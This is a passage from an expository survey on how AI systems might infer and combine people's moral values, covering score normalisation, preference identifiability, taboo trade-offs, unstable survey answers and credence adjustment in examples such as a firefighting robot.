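*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines rules for setting that second scale. Each rule rescales the theories' scores so that a chosen statistic is equal for every theory. Range normalisation equalises the distance between the scores of the best and worst options, while variance normalisation equalises the spread of scores around their mean. The paper tentatively favours variance, arguing that it comes closest to giving every theory equal influence.

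A narrow rule calculates the statistic from the options in the present decision. In the promise dilemma, it gives U and D equal gaps whether the promise is ordinary or grave, so the agent breaks either promise if its credence in U is above one half. A broad rule averages the statistic over all the decisions the agent might face. If the ordinary and the grave promise are equally likely, U has a range of 2 in both cases, and D has ranges of 1 and 3, which also average 2. The broad rule therefore leaves the scores unchanged, and the thresholds for breaking the two promises stay at one third and 0.6. If an engineer had tripled D's scores, the broad rule would have undone the change.

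Narrow rules can also lead to circular choices. With two options, narrow range normalisation sets the gap between them to 1 for every theory that prefers one to the other, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the theories with more total credence. Suppose three theories with equal credences rank the actions X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. The agent would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

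Broad rules avoid this but differ slightly from one another. Variance normalisation puts the threshold for the graver promise at 0.57 instead of 0.6, so an agent with a credence of 0.58 in U would break the promise under one rule and keep it under the other.

The next table applies several scales to the commuters. Each entry is a class's share multiplied by its preference for policy 3 over policy 10, so a negative number means the class prefers policy 10. Only entries in the same row are comparable.

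| Scale | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | +0.55 | −0.57 | +0.28 | Policy 3 |
| Financially-driven utilities × 0.4 | +0.22 | −0.57 | +0.28 | Policy 10 |
| Equal variance over the 16 schemes | +0.21 | −0.22 | +0.13 | Policy 3 |
| Equal range over the 16 schemes | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.04 | Policy 3 |
| Equal range over these two policies | +0.14 | −0.65 | +0.22 | Policy 10 |

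Neither of the broader rules supports shrinking the Financially-driven class's utilities. That class has a strong view about tax and is nearly indifferent to everything else, so its utilities are spread about as widely over the 16 schemes as the Want-it-all class's. To justify the factor of 0.4, an analyst would need separate evidence that the Financially-driven class is unusually consistent.

Normalising can also discard meaningful differences in the size of scores. Szabo and colleagues argue that the different orders of magnitude in their firefighting example cannot simply be normalised away, because a deontological score of −10,000 represents the force of an obligation. They keep the scores and change how the agent combines them. One of their rules ranks actions by their credence-weighted median score, which prevents a theory with a credence of 0.01 from dominating. But a theory with a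 credence above one half then always determines the ranking, however much is at stake according to the others. In the commuter example, this rule would choose policy 10, which the Want-it-all's prefer.

No method is generally accepted. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a researcher who worked on normalisation with MacAskill and Ord concedes that the work failed in a certain sense. Choosing a scale is still a moral decision that the designer has to make and defend.

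### Values or mistakes

The calculations so far assume that β is positive, so people usually do what their values favour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer who knows her complete policy, π, looks for pairs of p and R that satisfy p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one can define a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

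When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find three useless pairs among the simplest. In one, the person has no preferences and her planner just outputs π. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst action. Any genuine explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much shorter than these. Reversing both the planner and the reward produces another pair of about the same length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

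The promise dilemma has a milder version of this problem. A follower of D with β at −2 tends to act against her own principles. She breaks the promise with probability 0.881, the same as a follower of U with β at 1. She might believe that promises are binding but give in whenever someone needs help. Suppose the observer starts with equal credences in U and D and thinks that one in ten followers of D has β at −2. If the person keeps breaking promises at that rate, further choices in this dilemma will not drive the credence in D to zero. It will level off at 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09.

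The general argument relies partly on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that reasonable explanations are more complex than the useless ones. They support it by pointing to the amount of detail needed to describe human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. The reversal of signs needs a weaker assumption, only that the language can express negation briefly.

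Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number would be enough to learn the rest from data. They point to a method that starts by assuming people are noisily rational and then adjusts its model of their planning to fit systematic errors.

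Using a short list of moral theories and a positive β already makes strong assumptions of this kind. It excludes people who have no values, people who want strangers to suffer, and people who regularly act against their principles. To allow for the last group, an observer could also check whether someone apologises after breaking a promise, but would then need an assumption about what apologies reveal. These assumptions matter for an agent that is supposed to act on people's values better than they do, but not for a system that only imitates people, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

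### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

An observer with the right model of people's mistakes and unlimited data may still be unable to recover a unique reward function. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave the behaviour of a logit chooser exactly the same. One of them is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, adds the discounted number of the state the person enters, and subtracts the number of the state she leaves:

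R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let Φ be 1 while a promise is outstanding and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. A theory that gives credit for keeping promises then turns into one that condemns breaking them:

| | Making a promise | Keeping it | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped theory | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

Under both theories, making a promise and keeping it at the next step has a total value of 0.9, and making one and breaking it has a total of 0. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether someone admires people who keep promises or blames people who break them. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness doesn't need to know, because shaping one theory's scores doesn't change the best policy for the weighted sum. A rule that compares the theories' levels, such as the highest median, could give different results.

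Another change, with more serious consequences, moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Suppose that breaking the promise to help the strangers succeeds only half the time. One theory scores success at 4 and failure at 0, while another scores the attempt at 2 either way. Both give breaking the promise an expected score of 2, so their followers behave identically. If the chance of success drops to 10%, the first theory's expected score falls to 0.4 while the second's remains 2. Keeping the promise is still worth 1, so the first theory now favours keeping it, while the second still favours breaking it.

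Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward can depend on an action's outcome and the outcome probabilities change, behaviour in the old environment barely constrains which actions score highest under the learned reward in the new one. An agent could therefore learn a theory that fits every observation and still apply it wrongly after such a change.

The best remedy is to collect data in different environments. Watching the person when success is unlikely, and again when it is nearly certain, would show whether she cares about the result or the attempt. Combining different kinds of data can also help, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar questions open within a single environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who discount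 the future in ways the standard model does not allow. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an application often doesn't need a unique reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

### When the right theory is missing

Bayes' rule compares the theories on a list and gives no warning if all of them are wrong. Suppose someone breaks the promise 70% of the time. She fits neither U (88%) nor D (27%). In 50 choices she would typically choose A 35 times, which gives odds for U of

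(0.881 / 0.269)³⁵ × (0.119 / 0.731)¹⁵ ≈ 1.65 million to 1

As in Bayesian model averaging, the posterior settles on the candidate whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from her behaviour. The divergence per choice is 0.116 for U and 0.402 for D, so each choice raises the log odds for U by 0.286 on average. Only this difference affects the posterior, so the agent grows more confident in U without U fitting any better. Chance can also make the agent confident in the worse-fitting theory. In about one in twelve sets of 50 choices, the same person would choose A 30 times or fewer, and the odds would favour D.

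Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a misspecified model of what people want can lead to confident but disastrous decisions. A simple check is to simulate choices under the favoured theory and compare them with the data. About one in 2,000 simulated followers of U would choose A 35 or fewer times out of 50. An analyst running this check would reject U despite odds of over a million to one in its favour.

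The observer can also include an open-ended hypothesis, such as "she follows some other theory, and her probability of choosing A could be anything between 0 and 1". Suppose the observer starts with a credence of 0.1 in this hypothesis and 0.45 in each of U and D. After 35 choices of A out of 50, the observer's credence is 0.92 in the open-ended hypothesis and 0.08 in U. If the person had chosen A 44 times, as a typical follower of U would, the credence in the open-ended hypothesis would fall to 0.02. Including it therefore changes the observer's credences little when the list of theories is adequate.

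An open-ended hypothesis has no scores, so an agent can't use it to choose an action. A high credence in it is a reason to act cautiously, ask more questions and look for a better theory. One candidate is a composite theory with a trade-off weight of 0.62 on U, which predicts the 70% exactly. U alone with β at 0.42 also predicts it exactly, and would describe someone who cares only about welfare but chooses less consistently.

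### Prohibitions and taboo trade-offs

Adding a missing theory to the list helps only if the model can express it. Suppose a person believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. In a weighted sum, breaking a promise subtracts some finite amount, c, and each stranger she helps adds 1. If she chooses 50 times between keeping a promise and helping two strangers, and always keeps the promise, her choices indicate that c is greater than 2 but not how much greater.

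| Cost of breaking the promise | Probability of 50 refusals with two strangers | Probability of breaking the promise for ten strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

The 50 refusals barely favour an absolute prohibition over a penalty of 7. Yet an agent that used the penalty of 7 would almost certainly break the promise in order to help ten strangers, which the person would never do.

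Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, proposed a model that comes somewhat closer to a prohibition. People often object to exchanging something "sacred", such as a human life, for something "secular", such as money. The model adds a penalty for such exchanges to the usual weighted sum:

V(a) = Σₘ bₘ × xₘ(a) + τ × T(a)

T(a) is 1 if option a makes something sacred worse and something secular better than they are now, and 0 otherwise. The penalty, τ, should be negative. It doesn't apply to the reverse trade, since most people see nothing wrong with spending money to save a life.

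Chorus and colleagues tested the model on the commuter survey that Martinho and colleagues later analysed. They classed deaths and serious injuries as sacred and tax and travel time as secular, so 9 of the 16 schemes involved a taboo trade-off. The estimated penalty was −0.44, with a standard error of 0.23. This is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-tailed test, which they justify on the grounds that they had predicted the sign. Adding the penalty raised the log-likelihood from −721.2 to −719.5, too small an improvement to justify the extra parameter under the Bayesian information criterion.

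The evidence for a penalty on taboo trade-offs is stronger when the penalty can differ from person to person. In one such model, the penalty has a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53, and including it raises the log-likelihood by 22 points. But taken literally, the fitted normal distribution implies that about a third of people like taboo trade-offs. Chorus and colleagues also estimated a version that rules this out, and including the penalty still improved the fit.

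Because the penalty is finite, a large enough tax cut would outweigh it. With a tax weight of −1.05 for each 300 euros, a penalty of 0.44 is worth about 126 euros a year to each car owner. The model may describe many people correctly, since 29% of respondents supported the scheme that lowered tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths. Chorus and colleagues also cite a study of organ donation in which payment made people less inclined to donate, but a substantially larger one made them more inclined. However, the model cannot represent someone who would refuse any amount.

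The penalty doesn't help with the choice between policies 3 and 10 either. Both shorten travel time and increase injuries, so each incurs the penalty once, although only policy 3 also trades lives for a tax cut. The average commuter's estimated preference for policy 3 rises from 0.38 to 0.72, because the penalty takes over some of the weight the simpler model put on deaths. Counting each taboo trade-off separately would give policy 3 four penalties and policy 10 only one, but Chorus and colleagues could not estimate this version reliably from their 1,584 answers. They also failed to estimate a separate penalty for each kind of trade-off, although this had worked with 9,600 simulated answers.

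Even a well-estimated penalty might not belong in an agent's decisions. Chorus and colleagues suggest that people may feel this penalty only when they make the choice themselves, and probably less if a government imposes the policy. If so, the penalty measures the discomfort of making such a choice, and an AI system that decides for people would be wrong to count it against the outcome. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested a taboo trade-off model on healthcare decisions, where conflicts between lives and money are common.

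Lexicographic models can express absolute priority by ranking values and comparing options on the most important one first, using the next value only to break ties. Someone who puts preventing deaths first would reject any tax cut that caused one extra death. Chorus and colleagues object that these models rule out trade-offs in general, not just taboo ones. A designer could reserve the priority for sacred values and allow ordinary trade-offs among the rest.

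Strict priority also causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. If any chance of a death outweighs every other benefit, the agent can hardly let anyone drive. If one theory treats an act as infinitely bad, a credence of only 0.01 in that theory rules the act out, so the theory dominates the decision even more completely than in the firefighting example. The agent could instead rule out an act only when the combined credence of the theories that forbid it is above some threshold, but choice data cannot determine what the threshold should be.

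### Questions that separate theories

If two theories predict the same answers to every question, no number of answers will change the odds between them. In the commuter survey, a theory that gives strict priority to reducing deaths, then tax, then injuries, then travel time predicts the same answers as one that adds up the reductions with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each consequence changes by the same amount in every scheme, so the first weight always exceeds the other three combined. Varying the amounts would distinguish the two theories, because a person with these weights would accept one extra death a year for a tax cut of more than 120 euros, while a person with strict priorities would not accept it for any tax cut. Chorus and colleagues note that, for similar reasons, their design could not test models of regret or loss aversion.

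Better questions can reduce the number of answers needed. The composite theory with a weight of 0.62 on U and the less consistent version of U both predict that the person breaks the original promise 70% of the time. For the graver promise, which D scores at 3, they predict 52% and 70%. It would take more than 40 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 between them. If D scored the promise at 10, the predictions would be 7% and 70%, and about three answers would be enough. The predictions differ most in extreme cases, where people may also have had the least practice in choosing.

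Active learning can find such questions automatically, but only for the theories already being compared. If U and D, as written, both score only the attempt, comparing them gives the learner no basis for choosing questions that vary the chance of a successful rescue. The designer can set aside some questions the learner did not choose, including ones with unusual stakes and probabilities, and check how well the favoured theory predicts the answers.

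## Unstable answers and changed circumstances

Testing a theory on held-out questions assumes that the person would answer them the same way on another day. Researchers have checked this assumption by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. When the decision was difficult, many participants changed their answers when the same question was repeated. Even people who answer a survey consistently might choose differently in a real situation with different facts and pressures.

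### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, came back in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the second of two studies, each repeated pair appeared twice per session. The researchers analysed the participants who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

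A participant's stability on a pair is the share of her answers that favour the patient she chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. The second study gave these averages:

| Repeated pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
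| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Someone who chooses one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly selected occasions about 24% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a participant's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds on the second controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. Answers were less stable when the participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logit rule predicts for a person with fixed values.

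Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult comparisons reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but are also the ones she answers least reliably. An active learning method that looks for difficult comparisons will therefore collect many answers that she might not repeat.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with a similar design. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who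 return for several sessions may be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the rate among all recruits could be higher.

### Whether the weights change or only the answers

Both groups of researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session and measured how often the same participant's models made the same predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, these models agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons between two sessions. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules without mistakes. Models trained on different simulated sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session.

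The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated participants never made mistakes. A person with fixed weights who sometimes errs on close calls would also produce models that agree less often than the benchmark. The comparison between people also makes participants look less consistent than they are. Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. But the researchers trained the between-person models on all of each person's sessions and the within-person models on single sessions, and models trained on less data disagree more by chance.

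Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change, because they looked at the time between sessions. Random error should affect two sessions equally whether they are one day or ten days apart, but agreement between a person's session models fell slightly as the gap grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). They also split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their models. For the 153 people who were unstable in both, a neural network trained on one session usually made more errors as the number of questions since that session increased. A network trained on a participant's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the 147 people who were stable in both.

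The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), another kidney study, give a closer view of how such changes happen than *Moral Change or Noise?*, which contains no interviews. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether a patient's dependants matter. Another had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Participants could also make different assumptions at different times about information the question left out.

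The participant who reconsidered working hours may have cared about quality of life throughout and only later noticed that working hours were evidence of it. A model with a weight for working hours would record this as a change in her values, although she changed only her belief about what working hours indicate.

### Error, unsettled values and change of mind

An unstable answer can come from random error, from values that are unsettled, or from a real change of mind. These explanations can produce the same overall percentages and still require different likelihoods. Suppose three people each break the promise in the original dilemma 60% of the time over two weeks. Ana has a fixed trade-off weight of 0.47 on U and makes random errors. Ben's weight is 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others, with equal probability. Carla's is 0.8 throughout the first week and 0.2 throughout the second. With β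 at 1, the probability that two of their answers match depends on when they give them:

| | Same day | Different days, same week | Different weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (random error) | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Ben (unsettled values) | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Carla (change of mind) | 60% | 60% | 44% |

The ordinary likelihood, with one fixed weight w, is correct for Ana. Repeating a question helps estimate how consistent she is, and her old answers are as informative as her new ones.

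Ben needs a separate weight for each day, drawn from a distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The probability of his answers on day s is an average over the weights he might have had that day:

P(yₛ | m, σ) = ∫ Πq P(yₛq | wₛ) × N(wₛ | m, σ²) dwₛ

From ten answers given on a single day, the analyst can then learn a lot about that day's weight but much less about m. If the analyst used Ana's likelihood instead, the posterior would concentrate around whichever weight Ben had on the day of the survey. The fraction of days on which he favours welfare is also not his credence in U. He might be certain on each of those days that U is true, or he might never have thought about moral theories.

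For Carla, each day's weight should depend on the previous one:

wₛ ~ N(wₛ₋₁, τ²)

The parameter τ represents how quickly her values can change, and the agent should act on the latest weight. Pooling her answers would give 0.47, a weight she never had. The agent would then break the ordinary promise, because 0.47 is above the threshold of one third, although her present weight of 0.2 favours keeping it.

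A simpler method is to give older answers less influence. If each first-week answer counts half as much as a second-week answer, the best-fitting weight for Carla is 0.38, which is still too high. If it counts a tenth as much, the weight is 0.25 and the agent keeps the promise. But discounting Ana's answers in the same way would lose about 40% of their information for no benefit.

Keswani and colleagues similarly match remedies to causes. They suggest reweighting the data when the change is legitimate, using methods that tolerate noise when answers vary at random, and presenting more scenarios and waiting when someone's preferences are still forming.

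Finding out which remedy a person needs is difficult. An analyst would need roughly 300 pairs of answers to reliably distinguish Ben's same-day agreement of 60% from Ana's 52%. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a participant who attended every session gave 60 same-day pairs in total, half of them on questions that almost everyone answered the same way. Repeating questions within and between sessions can therefore help estimate how common each kind of instability is in a population, but it usually can't show which kind a particular person has.

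Even a clear change in people's answers over time does not establish that the later answers are better. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' stable group came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They might have worked out what they cared about, or they might have got tired and stopped reading the other features. An agent should follow the later answers in the first case and probably the earlier ones in the second. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

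### What a forced choice hides

All these likelihoods assume that the person had to choose one of the two options. In a pilot study for *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 60 participants answered 15 kidney questions in this way. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and they did so 275 times out of 930, or about 30% of the time. The two groups make it possible to compare three ways of treating indecision:

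| Treatment of indecision | Share of votes for the majority's patient |
|---|---|
| Offer the coin flip, then leave out those answers | 88.7% |
| Force a choice | 83.4% |
| Offer the coin flip, then count each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77.3% |

If undecided people chose at random when forced to choose, the last two figures should be about the same. The gap between them would be explained if the undecided participants had favoured the majority's patient about 71% of the time when forced. Many of them therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient without thinking the difference was large enough to decide who gets a kidney. This inference assumes that the two groups had similar views.

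Forced answers can mislead an observer about an undecided person. If she picks at random in the promise dilemma, the errors don't cancel, because B is stronger evidence than A. After ten random answers, five of each, the credence in U would fall from 0.5 to 0.04.

If a coin flip is allowed as a third answer, the observer can use a likelihood that includes it. One simple model scores the coin flip halfway between the two actions and applies the logit rule to all three options. A follower of U then flips the coin with probability 0.24 and a follower of D with probability 0.31, because D scores the actions closer together. Observing a coin flip lowers the credence in U only from 0.5 to 0.44.

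Boerstler and colleagues note that indifference can be a stable strategy, since someone who considers two patients equally deserving may choose either one on different days without changing her view. The result still matters to the patients, so an agent that learns someone is indifferent needs a fair procedure for choosing between the patients, such as a lottery. Her answers don't provide one unless the survey asks about it.

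Language models behave quite differently from people when offered the same options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 14 kidney questions 60 times each. In 17% of human answers, people chose the patient that the majority rejected. For the language models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%. This gap reflects both disagreement between people and hesitation within individuals, so the researchers also offered a coin flip. Most of the models almost never took it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which took it most often, did so much less often than people.

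Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin-flip option with statements that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the respondent needs more information. The models still rarely chose the undecided option.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more decisions from each person. With the coin flip available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. All four models began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. If people flip a coin about 30% of the time, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in about 70% of its flips. The trained models had therefore learned that people are sometimes undecided, but had learned little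 about when.

### Adjusting credences to the situation

Suppose a survey gives reliable credences, with stable answers and a way to express indecision. Szabo and Modgil argue that an agent should still adjust these credences to the situation it faces, because surveys leave out details that affect how much it should rely on each theory there.

Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues. An unconscious patient in the room on the right will die unless FROBO goes there. The robot can deal with only one fire. A utilitarian theory, u, favours the left room because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. A deontological theory, d, requires FROBO to help the person in immediate danger.

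FROBO has little time and computing power, so its prediction about the blockade may be wrong. With a more thorough analysis, it would have found that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. The duty to rescue the patient doesn't depend on this prediction. Szabo and Modgil therefore want to reduce utilitarianism's influence on the left room's score but not on the right room's.

To do this, they replace the usual single set of credences with a credence profile, which has a separate set for each action. A contextual feature, g(a, t), is a number above 0 and up to 1 that says how well theory t's evaluation of action a holds up under some condition, such as limited computing power. One of their two adjustment formulas multiplies the original credence by all the relevant features:

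cₐ(t) = α × g₁(a, t) × … × gₘ(a, t) × c(t)

The constant α makes the credences for each action sum to 1. Suppose the survey gave 0.6 for u and 0.4 for d, and the only contextual feature has a value of 0.1 for u's evaluation of the left room and 1 everywhere else. For the left room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which α scales to credences of 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

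Szabo and Modgil's other formula takes the minimum of the original credence and the feature values instead of their product, so a good value on one feature cannot make up for a bad value on another. It gives credences of 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

In their main example, u scores the left room at 1 and the right room at 0, while d scores them at 0 and 3. With the second formula, the totals are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right. The original credences give 0.6 and 1.2, so the adjustment doesn't change the decision. If d scored the right room at 1 instead, the original credences would give 0.6 for the left room and 0.4 for the right, so FROBO would go left. With either adjustment, it would go right.

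The framework also allows for conditions that count against rules. A rule against vehicles in a park works badly when an ambulance has to enter, so Szabo and Modgil would give rule-based theories less credence in unexpected situations. Another condition is having an option that the survey didn't offer. If a self-driving car can scrape along a tunnel wall instead of crashing into it, sacrificing the passenger may go beyond what morality requires, even if respondents thought it right when the only alternative was to kill three pedestrians.

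### An action that every theory prefers can lose

Using different credences for different actions has a surprising consequence. Szabo and Modgil replace d with v, a theory based on rules where they apply and on calculated consequences where they don't. Both u and v now rank the left room first. FROBO has so little computing power that all its calculations are unreliable, and only v's rule about rescuing the patient is unaffected.

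| | u's score | v's score | Adjusted credence in u | Adjusted credence in v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes right, although going left is better according to both theories. The two theories are equally unreliable about the left room, so the credences for that room stay the same. For the right room, most of the credence moves to v, which gives everything a higher score than the other theory does.

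This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustment formulas can cause such violations under expected choiceworthiness. Their proof relies on the facts that suitable features can turn the original credences into any credence profile, and that one theory's score for the worse action can be higher than another theory's score for the better one. Suitable features can therefore put nearly all the weight on the high score for the worse action and the low score for the better one.

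Szabo and Modgil do not think this is a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In a case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in the individual departments but lower rates overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the robot example, the theories correspond to departments, the rooms to men and women, and the adjusted credences to the share of applicants in each department. On this view, a combined ranking that ignores context is misleading.

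The analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who wants to know whether a department treats women worse should compare men and women within that department, because the overall rates also reflect where people applied. Similarly, FROBO has to choose a room, and the left one is better whichever theory is true. The room on the right has the higher total only because its average gives more weight to the theory with higher scores.

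The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If v scored the rooms at 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the difference between its scores would be the same, but the totals would be 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. With ordinary credences, subtracting 3 from all of v's scores would lower both totals equally and leave the ranking unchanged. With a credence profile, it lowers the right room's total more. Szabo and Modgil therefore need different theories' absolute scores to be comparable, which is a stronger requirement than MacAskill and colleagues' condition that differences be comparable.

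### Whether reliability belongs in a moral credence

An obvious objection is that the reliability of a prediction is an empirical matter. A slow processor gives FROBO a reason to doubt its forecast about the blockade, but not to doubt utilitarianism. The agent should therefore include its factual uncertainty in each theory's scores and leave its credences in the theories unchanged.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the insulin would save 30 people if the blockade continues and nobody if it ends, while going right would certainly save one. If FROBO thinks there is only a 10% chance that the blockade will continue, going left still saves 3 people on average, so utilitarianism favours the left room, as it would at any probability above one in thirty. Reducing the credence in utilitarianism because the forecast is unreliable would ignore what the theory already implies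 about acting on unreliable forecasts.

The same reasoning removes the apparent paradox. If the scores from u and v already account for the poor forecast and still rank the left room higher, there is no reason to go right. If they don't account for it, they are not yet the theories' considered evaluations. Once FROBO corrects them, v might rank the right room higher, and the theories would then disagree.

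Szabo and Modgil have a practical reply. FROBO's limited computing power may also prevent it from working out how unreliable its forecast is, so reducing the influence of a calculation that often goes wrong could be a useful shortcut. But the resulting number measures how far the robot should trust its own implementation of a theory, not the probability that the theory is true or the share of people who accept it. If the credences represent public support, the survey could ask people what FROBO should do when its forecasts are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil cite psychological research suggesting that people find utilitarian reasoning less appropriate when outcomes are uncertain. They don't claim that their formulas describe how people adjust credences or how agents should adjust them.

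As an alternative to adjusting survey results, Szabo and Modgil suggest that agents discuss particular decisions with their users. In their example, a language model reminds Sally that she has previously preferred holiday destinations with good-value hotels. She answers that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil interpret this as a change in her credences for this decision. But fixed values explain her answer just as well, since a good hotel is worth less to someone who is rarely in it. Even then, the dialogue is useful because it gives the assistant a fact it needs to apply her values correctly.

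### Replacing people with a language model

Judgments about particular situations can also come from a language model. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a method called AMULED, which needs no human answers during training. An agent first learns its main task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The language model GPT-4o-mini then judges the agent's available actions from five moral outlooks: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice.

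For each outlook, Dubey and colleagues give the language model a description of the situation and tell it to act with a credence of 1 in that outlook and 0 in the others. The model reasons about the situation and returns a probability for each action, and they treat these probabilities as the outlook's belief about which action is best. These beliefs are not choiceworthiness scores, because they omit the stakes that expected choiceworthiness would weigh. A belief of 0.6 could reflect a slight preference or doubt about a matter of life and death.

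To combine the beliefs, the researchers use a technique designed for merging readings from several sensors. It first measures the disagreement between each pair of outlooks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(m₁, m₂) = H((m₁ + m₂) / 2) − ½ H(m₁) − ½ H(m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two outlooks' beliefs and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical. The method gives less credibility to outlooks that disagree strongly with the rest, then adjusts for how uncertain each one is. It then combines the beliefs using Dempster's rule. For beliefs about single actions, this means multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1.

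The comparison with sensors is questionable at both steps. If four thermometers agree and a fifth gives a very different reading, the fifth is probably broken, but a moral outlook that forbids an action four others permit may be right. In a simple version of the method, where an outlook's credibility is inversely proportional to its average divergence from the others, four identical outlooks would get about 24% of the weight each and the fifth 6%. These weights represent neither belief in the outlooks nor public support for them.

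Dempster's rule also assumes the sources are independent. If five outlooks each give an action a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, the rule returns 0.88 for the action, while an average would be 0.6. The increase would make sense if five independent sources had reached the same conclusion. In AMULED, all five judgments come from one language model, so its mistake about the situation could affect every outlook.

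The combined belief in each action, f(B), becomes a reward for further training. A penalty discourages the new policy from departing too far from the original one:

r = f(B) − λ × KL(π_new ‖ π_base)

Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two toy tasks. In one, a robot crosses an 8 × 8 grid to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic.

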